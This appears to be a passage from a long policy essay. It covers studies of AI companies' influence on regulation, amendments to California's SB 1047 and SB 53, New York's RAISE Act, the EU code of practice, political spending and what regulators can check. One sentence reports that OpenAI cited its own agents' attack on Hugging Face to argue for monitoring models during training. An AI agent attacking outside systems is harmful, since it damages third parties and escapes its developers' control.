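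The FDA's approval of Aduhelm, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, was sharply disputed. One of the drug's two main trials had failed and the other had partly succeeded. In November 2020 none of the FDA's outside advisers voted to accept the better trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. The agency approved the drug in June 2021 because it removed a protein from the brain that might be linked to the disease. Two House committees later counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in a single year, and criticised them for writing a briefing document for the advisers together. Such close contact may be the best way to understand complicated evidence, but it may also weaken a reviewer's independence. The FDA did not lack information, since its own statistician had the full data and concluded that they did not show a benefit. He put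 his objections in the papers that the advisers read, but senior officials still approved the drug.

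## Studies of industry influence on AI policy

Unlike the congressional committees that investigated Boeing and the approval of Aduhelm, researchers who study AI companies' influence on policy mostly can't obtain internal documents. They have instead interviewed policy experts, coded news reports and counted the sources that companies cite in public comments. Their findings seem to conflict on how worried the public should be.

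### What policy experts saw in early 2024

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews about American policy on general-purpose AI in January and February 2024. They spoke to a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, including four organisations in Europe and Britain. They did not approach anyone then working for a company developing general-purpose models, so the interviews lack the developers' perspective.

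The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways in which industry can influence policy and asked which ones mattered most in AI.

| Mechanism | Interviews that raised it (of 17) | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems and remedies policymakers discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings with officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding research or supplying the computing power it needs |
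| Information management | 9 | Withholding information or releasing only favourable examples |
| Status | 7 | Policymakers' deference to technical expertise or to well-known executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored content, joint events and close ties with journalists |
| Information overload | 1 | Giving officials more material than they can assess |

These numbers show how many interviews a mechanism came up in, which may have little to do with how much it changes policy. Showing interviewees a list may also have prompted them to mention mechanisms they would otherwise have left out.

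As an example of agenda-setting, some experts worried that developers' own safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, had in effect set the agenda for regulation before any legislature acted. A former congressional staffer described another method, in which companies move the argument to technical details, and compared it to debating strategy with the military using statistics that only the military can produce. Wei and colleagues add that technical discussion can also improve a rule and that self-regulation is often beneficial.

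The interviews also suggest how industry money could affect academic advice without corrupting anyone. A company can offer advisory posts, professorships or time away from teaching to researchers who already share its views. Policymakers will then hear those views more often than they would have otherwise.

Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One said that barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run costs billions of dollars. Another thought developers were not yet seeking such barriers because they had not managed to commercialise their products. That reason no longer holds for the largest developers. The former staffer suggested that a large company might want its existing practices written into law, which would cost it little and force its competitors to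 match them.

Most interviewees did not think that industry had captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warn against concluding from their work that it had. No government in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI at the time, so the interviewees had no enforcement record to judge.

The study is best read as a record of what a small, hand-picked group of outsiders believed in early 2024. Anonymity probably made them more candid, but it also makes their stories hard to check. The same concern came up in 15 of 17 interviews. This may be because the influence is obvious, or because the interviewees read the same articles, attend the same events and have come to share an opinion.

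### Counting mechanisms in news reports

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market power, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. They searched 100 news articles for these mechanisms and found 249 instances.

The articles came from two sources. One was a group of seven experts who had met weekly for ten months to discuss news stories about AI regulation. The researchers drew 25 articles at random from 100 that the group had collected, mainly to check whether the list of mechanisms covered what journalists were reporting. All 25 contained at least one mechanism, as expected, because the group had deliberately collected articles about capture.

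The other 75 were Reuters stories. The researchers searched Google News for AI policy coverage around the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act, and got 24,629 results. They kept only Reuters because an analysis of news sites had rated it the most reliable. Filtering by words in the title left 683 articles, and a manual check for relevance left 181, from which they sampled 75. Eleven of these contained no mechanism.

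| | 25 collected articles | 75 Reuters articles |
|---|---|---|
| Instances found | 79 | 170 |
| Instances per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Articles that mention lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Articles that mention a revolving door | 24% | 5% |

Lobbying appeared in ten of the 25 collected articles and in about two of the 75 from Reuters. A different mix of the two sources would have produced a very different total, so 249 is a poor measure of anything outside these articles.

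Two members of the team read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same mechanisms for 44 and none of the same for 35. They then discussed the differences, agreed on a final set of labels and dropped any for which one of them thought the evidence too thin. One reader, for example, had labelled a partnership between the French AI company Mistral and a German defence start-up as economic coercion of a government. The team decided that coercion required an explicit threat and removed the label. Discussion catches mistakes, but so much initial disagreement suggests that another team could arrive at a different count.

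Birhane and colleagues state that their study does not try to quantify how much capture occurs, and that it cannot show whether the mechanisms affected regulation. This is partly because of what the study counts as an instance. An executive's public complaint about unfair rules counts, as does an official's repetition of an industry argument, even if the official simply found the argument convincing. Evasion of the law, one of the most common categories, includes companies ignoring or stretching privacy, copyright, labour and competition law. That may be serious misconduct, but capture requires influence over the people who write the rules, and a company that breaks a rule has not necessarily influenced them.

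The study's conclusions are much stronger than this caveat would suggest. Birhane and colleagues write that their findings show the breadth and depth of regulatory capture, and that policymakers should treat it as an emergency. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, the AI Accountability Lab's public summary of the work, presents the 249 instances as "cases fitting capture patterns". It also describes all 100 articles as coming from the period around the summits and negotiations, although the researchers selected only the 75 Reuters articles that way.

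The study is more useful as a guide to arguments against regulation. The researchers judged that 49 of the 100 articles contained at least one argument that served to justify capture. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and complaints about red tape (15). Reuters articles from around the Paris summit in early 2025 contained about three mechanisms each, up from about two in the earlier periods. Companies may have become more assertive, or journalists may have started to quote them more.

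### What businesses put in public comments

The third study looked at documents that companies themselves send to the government. When an American agency proposes a rule or asks for information, it opens a docket, a public file to which anyone can submit comments. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 dockets at ten federal agencies. The researchers chose dockets that were strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance.

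The study started with 13,698 comments and removed 10,452 shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals. It also left out near-identical comments from mass campaigns. A language model then extracted the sources that each comment cited. When checked against a hand-labelled sample, about 80% of the citations it extracted were correct, and it found between 81% and 90% of the citations in the sample, depending on the type.

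Longer comments contain more citations, so Tran and colleagues used a statistical model to compare comments of equal length. They also adjusted for some organisations commenting repeatedly and some dockets attracting more citations than others.

| Commenter | Expected citations in a comment of typical length | Compared with business |
|---|---|---|
| University | 9.6 | 2.4 times |
| Civil society organisation | 9.3 | 2.3 times |
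| Government body | 8.6 | 2.2 times |
| Trade association or coalition | 6.7 | 1.7 times |
| Business | 4.0 | – |
| Individual | 2.5 | 0.6 times |

Businesses mostly cited websites. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did, and civil society organisations cited more of every kind of source. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited legal sources about three times as often as businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which companies describe their experience and their associations make the legal case. If so, looking only at companies' comments understates the evidence that industry supplies.

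Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that companies achieve information capture through public comments alone. If AI companies were overwhelming agencies with technical material, as in Wagner's theory, their comments should contain more technical evidence than other commenters' do, but they contained less.

This is useful evidence against a simple version of the theory, but the method does not rule out other versions. Wagner is concerned with the total amount of material, which a comparison of comments of equal length does not take into account. In the model, doubling a comment's length multiplies its citations by about 2.4, so a business comment of twice the typical length would cite as many sources as a university comment of typical length. The researchers also excluded reports and papers that commenters attached to their main document, although only 165 submissions had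 more than one attachment.

Citations are also a poor measure of the unpublished information that sets AI developers apart. A developer that describes an unpublished safety test has nothing to cite, yet a regulator may find the description more persuasive than many references to public research. The 709 comments in the business category come from all kinds of companies, so their average reveals little about the few that train frontier models.

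### Who cites their own work

Tran and colleagues expected businesses to cite their own work more than others did, as food companies had done in an earlier study of public health consultations. They found no reliable difference. Of 779 commenters, 55.8% cited themselves at least once, but the top 5% accounted for 54.8% of all self-citations. Those 38 organisations were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. The risk that a commenter will fill a docket with its own evidence therefore seems to depend more on the organisation than on its sector.

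In a follow-up, the researchers looked at commenters' citations of their own research articles. Preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, made up 64.1% of these citations among businesses (75 of 117), 48.6% among civil society organisations and 38.5% among universities. This is weak evidence that companies are feeding regulators unchecked research, because the business sample is small, and Tran and colleagues offer the finding as a direction for further study. Preprints are also normal in AI. They made up 41.9% of all the research that commenters cited, and businesses did not use them significantly more than other groups once the model adjusted for length and repeated comments.

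Tran and colleagues found that, for research articles, 40.3% of the works universities cited were their own, compared with 15.6% for businesses. These figures contradict the statement in their discussion that businesses most often refer to their own research. The true gap may be smaller, because the researchers could identify the author's employer more reliably for research articles than for websites, and businesses mainly cite websites. The count could easily miss a company's links to its own blog or technical reports.

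The title's "honest brokers" are experts who widen the range of options a policymaker considers, whereas advocates narrow it. Tran and colleagues classed civil society organisations as honest brokers because these organisations cited many kinds of source. This reading is generous, because a campaign group can cite a law, a newspaper and three academic papers that all support the same demand. The researchers also did not record which policies the comments favoured.

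It is also unclear how much comments change rules. In the earlier research that Tran and colleagues review, some studies found that businesses had little advantage, but later ones with more data found that businesses had disproportionate influence. One study of 854 federal rules found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited and rejected comments from well-resourced groups, perhaps to protect the rule in court. Many of the 40 AI dockets have not led to a regulation, so there was no final rule to compare with the comments.

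### Safety work as an argument against regulation

Companies can also influence policy through the technology they build. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) borrow a distinction from legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 work on file-sharing networks and copyright. A technology can help a company avoid an existing law or change what future laws will require.

Their main example of avoidance is the use of techniques that protect privacy. In 2021 Google asked the EU to prioritize these techniques in its planned AI Act, and argued that using them would make it difficult to give authorities direct access to datasets. The techniques may well protect people's data, but they would also leave regulators with less to inspect, which can increase information asymmetry.

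Yew and Judge argue that safety tests change future law by steering regulators towards voluntary commitments such as developers' safety frameworks. In 2023, OpenAI told the US government that official efforts should go into developing testing methods, which it described as "nascent". In 2024, Anthropic gave a similar reason for not making California's proposed safety bill, SB 1047, too prescriptive too early. By 2025, however, Anthropic described its tests in its safety framework as "strong evidence" of what a model can do, and OpenAI committed in its own framework to "science-backed" tests.

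The companies could reasonably reply that testing had improved in the meantime, or that a company can revise its own framework faster than a legislature can amend a law. But a developer that considers a test good enough to justify releasing a model has to explain why the test is too immature to use in a legal requirement. Tran and colleagues also notice that AI companies call for evidence-based policy while business comments cite few sources. They suggest these calls may be a way to delay regulation, although a short list of references does not show why a company wants more evidence.

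Yew and Judge argue that a technology can be useful both for safety and against regulation. They do not claim that these technologies fail to protect people. Their evidence is companies' submissions and public statements, and they do not test whether any legislator changed a rule in response. Good tests would give an honest developer the same regulatory advantage as a cynical one, so the advantage alone is weak evidence of motive.

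According to Longterm Wiki's summary of *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), Metcalf considers AI safety rules particularly vulnerable to capture because powerful incumbents can exploit them for economic or political advantage. This concern is closer to Stigler's theory than to the views of Wei and colleagues' interviewees, most of whom feared weak rules. Tran and colleagues point to regulators' reliance on companies' technical expertise. A company that knows which safeguards are expensive could propose requiring the ones its rivals can't afford, or persuade a regulator that all of them are too expensive.

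### Why the findings differ

Birhane and colleagues call capture an emergency, Tran and colleagues find little sign of it in comments, and most of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study thought it had not happened yet. Much of this apparent disagreement disappears when each kind of influence is considered separately.

| Kind of influence | Interviews (Wei and colleagues) | Reuters articles (Birhane and colleagues) | Public comments (Tran and colleagues) |
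|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying and private meetings | Advocacy raised in 13 of 17 | Lobbying in 3% of articles | Outside the study |
| Framing the debate | Agenda-setting raised in 15 of 17 | Among the commonest categories | Outside the study, because the agency had already chosen its question |
| Volume of technical material | Overload raised in 1 of 17 | No such category | Businesses cited fewer sources at equal length |
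| Influence on research | Academic capture raised in 10 of 17 | Includes company funding of research | Records who wrote the research, but not who paid for it |
| Effect on a final rule | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

Lobbying looks common in the interviews but rare in the Reuters articles, probably because reporters usually cover an executive's speech at a summit but seldom a private dinner with an official. A study of news reports will therefore find much more public argument than private persuasion, so the 3% figure is not evidence that AI companies seldom lobby.

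Tran and colleagues' result fits the interviews better than it first appears. Information overload came up in only one interview, where the example was the large number of industry comments on a voluntary risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American standards agency. The other experts worried mainly about influence that begins before an agency opens a docket or takes place outside it. If a company persuades an agency to ask how to encourage voluntary testing, instead of whether to require tests, the number of sources the company cites in its reply may not matter much.

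Tran and colleagues acknowledge that industry has an enormous advantage over other commenters in lobbying, media coverage and congressional testimony. Comments show only what a company is willing to say in public. Wei and colleagues cite press reports that many companies publicly supporting AI regulation are much less supportive in private. News articles and dockets are unlikely to reveal many of these private conversations.

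None of these studies can establish capture, because none compares a final rule with the rule policymakers would have made without the developers' influence. Suppose developers ask for ten changes to a bill and the final law contains six of them. If legislators would have made five of the six anyway, because universities and small firms also wanted them, the developers' influence explains only one. That change would amount to capture only if it also left the public worse off. Even researchers who had successive drafts and every group's private requests would still need evidence of why legislators accepted or refused each change.

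## How AI safety laws changed while developers lobbied

Comparing a bill's drafts with companies' letters can show whether the text moved towards what developers asked for. The fullest record comes from California, where State Senator Scott Wiener wrote two AI safety bills in two years. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, a year later.

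### Anthropic's terms for SB 1047

SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety framework, which the bill called a "safety and security protocol", before training began. They would also have needed a way to shut the model down and an outside auditor. The state could have sued a developer whose precautions fell short, even if no harm had occurred. A new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have issued guidance on which precautions were adequate.

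In July 2024, Anthropic (2024) told an Assembly committee that it would support the bill only with substantial changes. It proposed that, before any harm occurred, the state act only against developers that failed to publish or follow a protocol, lied about it, or posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In exchange, if a catastrophe happened, a weak protocol would count against the developer when a court decided whether it had taken reasonable care. Anthropic also wanted to abolish the Frontier Model Division, allow 15 days instead of 72 hours for reporting incidents, and remove whistleblower rules that covered contractors.

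Anthropic's main argument was that nobody yet knew the best safety practices. Its leaders had spent months drafting the company's own framework, and found many ambiguities in it the first time they applied it to a product. Anthropic argued that an agency that had never built such a model might require the wrong precautions. It also thought the 72-hour reporting deadline would distract the people dealing with the incident. These arguments are reasonable, but a company that only wanted weaker rules would make them too.

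In August, legislators dropped the proposed division and narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred. They kept the compulsory audits, the short reporting deadline and the broad whistleblower rules. Anthropic (2024) then wrote to Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own version, and that its benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain of this.

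Wiener linked the changes to the letter, saying he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" and addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*). He had already changed the bill for developers who release their models openly. Some members of Congress also wanted changes. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the amendments had made the bill clearer and more flexible, but still saw substantial problems. So Anthropic almost certainly influenced the text, but it was one of several groups pushing in a similar direction.

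Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of experts for an alternative. Their June 2025 report favoured public disclosure, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and risk assessments by outsiders.

### What legislators took out of SB 53

SB 53 was milder from the start, with no ban on releasing dangerous models and no new regulator. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, but they could decide what went into it. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. Wiener accepted several additions the committee proposed, including outside audits from 2030.

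On 5 September, a week before the final votes, legislators removed or softened much of this. An analysis by the California Legislature (2025) lists 13 changes. The table shows the most important ones beside the public requests that most closely matched them. "Trade groups" means the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which wrote jointly.

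| Provision | July 2025 text | Final text | Closest public request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None | Some people who commented on the experts' draft report said the field was immature |
| Annual revenue above which the full duties apply | $100 million | $500 million | OpenAI wanted to exempt smaller developers; trade groups opposed any size test |
| Report on each new model | Detailed results and reasoning | Summaries, which can form part of a system card | Trade groups asked for this |
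| Risk assessments of internal deployment | Developer publishes them | Developer sends the state a confidential summary | Trade groups warned that detailed disclosure could help attackers |
| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Not covered by the new protections | Anthropic had asked for this in SB 1047 |
| Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Developer reports it | Developer reports it only if it leads to death or injury | Trade groups wanted narrower definitions of incidents |
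| Changes to which companies count as large developers | Attorney General decides | Department of Technology advises the legislature | Trade groups objected to the Attorney General's power |

Most of these changes reduced what a large developer must do or disclose. The July text would also have required a developer to tell the state when a model first crossed one of the developer's own danger thresholds. The final text dropped this from the list of reportable incidents, although a developer must still publish a summary of risk assessment results when it releases the model.

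The signed law lowered the maximum fine for dangerous developers but could in principle raise it for careless ones, a more mixed change than the legislature's summary suggests. The July text reserved its $10 million maximum for a repeated, knowing violation that put lives at risk. It capped the fine for an unknowing, harmless violation at $10,000 and gave the developer 30 days to fix a first offence without paying anything. The signed law, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), has no grace period and a single ceiling of $1 million, with the amount depending on severity. The trade groups complained that a paperwork error could now cost $1 million.

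The drop in fines is much clearer when SB 53 is compared with SB 1047, which was vetoed. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the first fine could have reached $100 million, a hundred times the limit in SB 53.

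### Requests that failed, and changes that went further

Developers and their trade groups did not get everything they asked for. The trade groups wanted 60 days to correct any violation and more flexibility on the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. The final law has no correction period and keeps the deadline, though a developer can amend its report later. The groups still opposed the bill after the September changes.

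OpenAI made a more ambitious request in August 2025. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. His best argument was that federal testers have access to secret information and national security expertise that a state lacks. He also argued that inconsistent state rules would burden American companies while Chinese competitors ignored them.

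California accepted a small part of this idea. A developer can follow a federal standard instead of the state's, but only for reporting incidents, and only if a state agency finds the federal standard at least roughly as strict. Breaking the federal standard then counts as breaking state law. Signing the EU code does not count as compliance, though OpenAI had asked the state to accept it, because legislators insisted on equivalent duties.

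By contrast, legislators went further than the trade groups had asked by leaving contractors unprotected. In July the groups objected to defining contractors as employees, but suggested a new term, "covered person", that would protect both. The final law protects only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. In 2024 Anthropic had asked for contractors to be removed, arguing that the rule could cover anyone from data labellers to food vendors. A narrower rule for contractors who test models would have met that objection and kept a useful source of information.

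SB 53 let developers decide what their frameworks contain, as Anthropic had wanted in 2024, but it did not add the liability that was supposed to balance that freedom. Anthropic endorsed the bill even though its own August 2024 letter had warned that disclosure alone would let companies declare very weak practices and face little more than public disapproval. SB 53 does fine developers that break their own frameworks, but a developer with a weak framework has few commitments to break.

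### Weaker duties and few new barriers

SB 53 was a poor way for large developers to shut out newcomers, because its full duties applied only to companies above a revenue threshold. The committee added a $100 million threshold to protect start-ups and noted that Anthropic had recently used the same figure in its own proposal. Anthropic had published that proposal on 7 July, nine days before the committee's hearing. Legislators then raised the threshold to $500 million, which exempted more companies from the full duties.

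The smallest frontier developers did gain some obligations. Under the July text, a company with revenue below $100 million had no duties, however powerful its model. Under the final law, any company that trains a model with enough computing power must publish a basic report and disclose serious incidents. But the basic report covers items such as the release date and supported languages, and the law's civil fines apply only to large developers, so these obligations would do little to discourage a company that could afford to train such a model.

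The trade groups' position fits the barrier theory better than the law does. They argued that SB 53 should regulate risky models regardless of the developer's size, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model. Stigler's theory would predict that established firms oppose an exemption for small ones. But the groups also wanted to exempt large, low-risk models, which would have helped their bigger members directly. Newsom's experts also had doubts about judging a developer by its size, so the argument was not just commercial.

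Anthropic gave a different competitive reason for supporting SB 53. It said the bill would formalise what Anthropic and several other developers already did, and that without a law, competition might push them to cut back on safety and disclosure. Senator Scott Wiener's office similarly described the bill as turning voluntary commitments into a "level playing field". A legal requirement suits companies that already follow these practices, but the public may also benefit, because a company can easily drop a voluntary promise when a competitor is about to release a better model.

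### Whether the changes improved the law

Some of the changes have a good public-interest defence. A developer that had to publish its assessments of internal deployment would probably redact anything sensitive, and the state might learn more from a confidential summary. The trade groups compared publishing security measures in detail to a bank putting its camera locations online. Moving incident reports from the Attorney General to the Office of Emergency Services may have had a practical reason too. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) reported that the Justice Department expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year, and could not absorb the cost.

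Legislators also strengthened parts of the bill. The committee lowered the threshold for a "catastrophic" risk from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, and this change stayed in the bill. The September text added an explicit duty for developers to comply with their published framework. The earlier text had required them only to write, implement and publish it.

The decision to drop audits is harder to defend. Few firms could do the work in 2025, but the requirement would have started in 2030 to give the market time to grow. Newsom's experts had called outside assessment essential. Illinois has since introduced annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, so lawmakers in at least one state consider a shorter wait feasible. Dropping audits is therefore better evidence of industry influence than the bill's emphasis on disclosure, which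 Newsom's experts had recommended. It is still not proof, since Newsom had already vetoed one bill with compulsory audits and Wiener may have wanted to avoid a second veto.

Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, the three groups that sponsored SB 53, still backed it after the September changes. They presumably thought the weaker law was better than none. If they were right, any capture here would be weak in Moss and Carpenter's terms, and the remedy would be to repair the law.

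In August 2026, according to Goryachev (2026), OpenAI urged California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation, citing its own agents' attack on Hugging Face. The following month, the company backed four more state bills, including SB 813, on independent risk assessments, and AB 1405, on standards for AI auditors (Nair, 2026, *OpenAI Endorses California Safety Bills*).

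Nair interprets this as an attempt to build a "regulatory moat" around the largest companies, but also reports that OpenAI wanted national rules to exempt start-ups and openly released models. Those exemptions would free most newcomers from the rules. OpenAI may have learned from the attack, or it may have expected stricter rules and wanted to help write them. Either way, it asked for stronger duties in 2026, which we would not expect if it were simply lobbying for weak rules.

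### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before SB 53 was final. The RAISE Act set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. California's Assembly committee also listed compulsory audits and whistleblower protections among the act's provisions, but it cited an earlier version of the bill, so the text that passed may not have included them.

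Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The amended version cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It kept the 72-hour deadline, which is a fifth of the time California allows, and created an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. The act takes effect in January 2027.

| Provision | RAISE as passed in June 2025 | RAISE as amended | SB 53 |
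|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting most incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum fine, first violation | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violations | $30 million | $3 million | $1 million |

New York's lower maximum fine fits the prediction that developers seek weak rules, but its short 72-hour deadline does not, because Anthropic had argued against the same deadline in California. The New York changes also show little sign of creating a new barrier to entry, since a lower maximum fine does not keep small firms out.

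The main argument for the amendments is that companies can follow one set of rules more easily than two. Lehane had made this argument to Newsom four months earlier, and a governor could find it persuasive without any pressure from OpenAI. But the two states' laws would also have been consistent if California had adopted New York's larger fines. Because California's milder law came first, the argument for consistency became an argument for lowering New York's penalties. A developer that wins a concession in the first state may therefore get it in the second without asking again.

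### The EU code of practice

Independent experts wrote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI on behalf of the European Commission. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and took comments from developers, academics and campaign groups. The final text appeared in July 2025.

The code narrowed most clearly in the list of risks a developer must always assess. The first draft named six, including large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research. The final code names four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must consider other risks when deciding what to assess, but they have more discretion over those. The shorter list reduces developers' duties. It could also be an improvement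 if they put the effort they save into the most severe dangers, though people harmed by biased systems may disagree.

Harmful manipulation stayed on the list even though OpenAI had stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk in its own framework that April. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to sign the code, but Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the AI Act. Meta's refusal suggests that the drafting did not simply give the industry what it wanted.

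Drafting the code did little to change the position of newcomers, because the AI Act had already settled which models fall under the strictest rules. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if the computing power used to train it exceeds a threshold. That threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53, and the Act has no comparable exemption based on revenue. The Act could therefore affect a smaller firm sooner than SB 53 would.

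OpenAI's letter to Newsom shows why the code matters outside Europe. If California had treated signing the code as compliance, every concession developers won from the drafters in Brussels would also have weakened their duties in California.

### Money on both sides

Developers and investors were also preparing to spend on elections while these rules took shape. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that two new super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates, launched before the September changes to SB 53. Meta set up one, Meta California. The other, Leading the Future, was backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. Transformer described the PACs' mission as discouraging AI regulation "at all costs".

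Leading the Future started with commitments of more than $100 million, a hundred times the largest fine SB 53 allows for a single violation. In November 2025 it announced that it would oppose Alex Bores, the Assembly member who sponsored RAISE, in the 2026 Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Hochul signed the amended RAISE Act the following month. The timing is consistent with an attempt to frighten other legislators, but it does not show that Hochul or anyone else changed a clause because of the group's opposition to Bores.

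In February 2026 Anthropic, a frontier developer, gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. A co-founder of a rival developer was funding efforts to prevent laws requiring such safeguards.

Spending totals are a poor guide to influence over a particular law. A political committee with $100 million may change votes before it has spent anything, because legislators know it could spend the money against them. A company can also spend heavily and lose. Lobbying disclosures usually list the bills a company lobbied on and the amount it paid, but not the clauses it wanted to change.

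### Records that would show who changed a clause

A match between a company's request and the final text does not show that the company caused the change, even if no other group asked for it. The governor may have insisted on it, or legislators may have cut a provision to save money or win the last few votes. A company can also ask for something it already knows is coming, which makes it look more influential than it was. A mismatch can hide influence, because a developer might publicly oppose a bill that it has privately helped to soften.

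The public record of private discussions about SB 53 is incomplete. The San Francisco Public Press reported that Anthropic gave technical assistance on the bill and that Wiener held discussions with TechNet. When the newspaper sought records of how the bill's whistleblower protections shrank, a legislative committee disclosed no direct communications with Wiener or his staff. The newspaper explained that the committee relied on an exemption that permits but does not require it to withhold such records. Wiener said in November 2025 that he could not recall key details of the last-minute changes.

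The most useful records would be the dated, marked-up drafts that companies sent to legislators and the drafting instructions Wiener's office gave the legislature's lawyers. An unusual phrase that appeared in a company's draft a few days before it appeared in the bill would be strong evidence that the wording came from the company. Emails and meeting notes from the governor's office could show whether Newsom had threatened a veto over audits, and whether a developer had asked him to. Investigators would need the same records from universities, campaign groups and small firms.

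## What AI regulators are told and what they can check

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make large AI developers report on their own safety work. None of these laws expressly gives officials the right to test a model, so regulators in those states depend mostly on documents the developers wrote. The European Union's AI Act does give the European Commission that right, at least on paper.

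New York and Illinois modeled their laws on California's SB 53. New York's governor signed the final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three laws put their main duties on companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

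| Law | What the developer must report | Who sets the standard | Who tests | Can the regulator demand records or access? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework; summaries of risk assessments at release and for internal use; serious incidents within 15 days | Developer | Developer | The act creates no special power | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same, but incidents within 72 hours | Developer | Developer | A state office can add reporting duties, but has no express right to test | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
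| Illinois, SB 315 (framework and audits from 2028) | The same as New York, plus a yearly audit report | Developer | Developer; an auditor it hires checks compliance | Officials can ask for the audit report, with redactions | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Technical documents, a summary of training data, and serious incidents "without undue delay" | The Act, with a voluntary code; the developer fills in the details | Developer; the Commission can run its own evaluations | Yes, including model access and source code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

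### What the states receive

SB 53 lists ten subjects that a safety framework must cover, including thresholds, safeguards and internal use, but sets no minimum for any of them. New York is slightly stricter because it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject.

New York's new office can also write rules that require further reports, for example after a serious incident. Its power to require a stricter framework is less clear. A bill introduced in May 2026 would make the office set minimum standards, and LegiList's *S 10456* (2026) lists it as in committee. The bill's sponsor presumably thinks the office needs the extra authority.

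The states also differ on who decides when a regulator hears about internal deployment. By default, developers in all three send a summary every three months. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule and only has to inform the state, but in New York the office has to agree to it.

A developer may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and keep the full version for five years. SB 53 does not give officials a new power to demand that version, so California's Attorney General would have to rely on the office's general powers. All three states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A developer that lies risks penalties, but an official who sees only a summary may have no reason to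 suspect a lie.

The public will learn even less than regulators, because all three states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests. Each state will instead publish a yearly report with anonymous, combined figures, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

Of the three states, only Illinois requires an audit, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as the most significant difference from the other two. As in Gujarat before the trial, the company chooses and pays its auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result.

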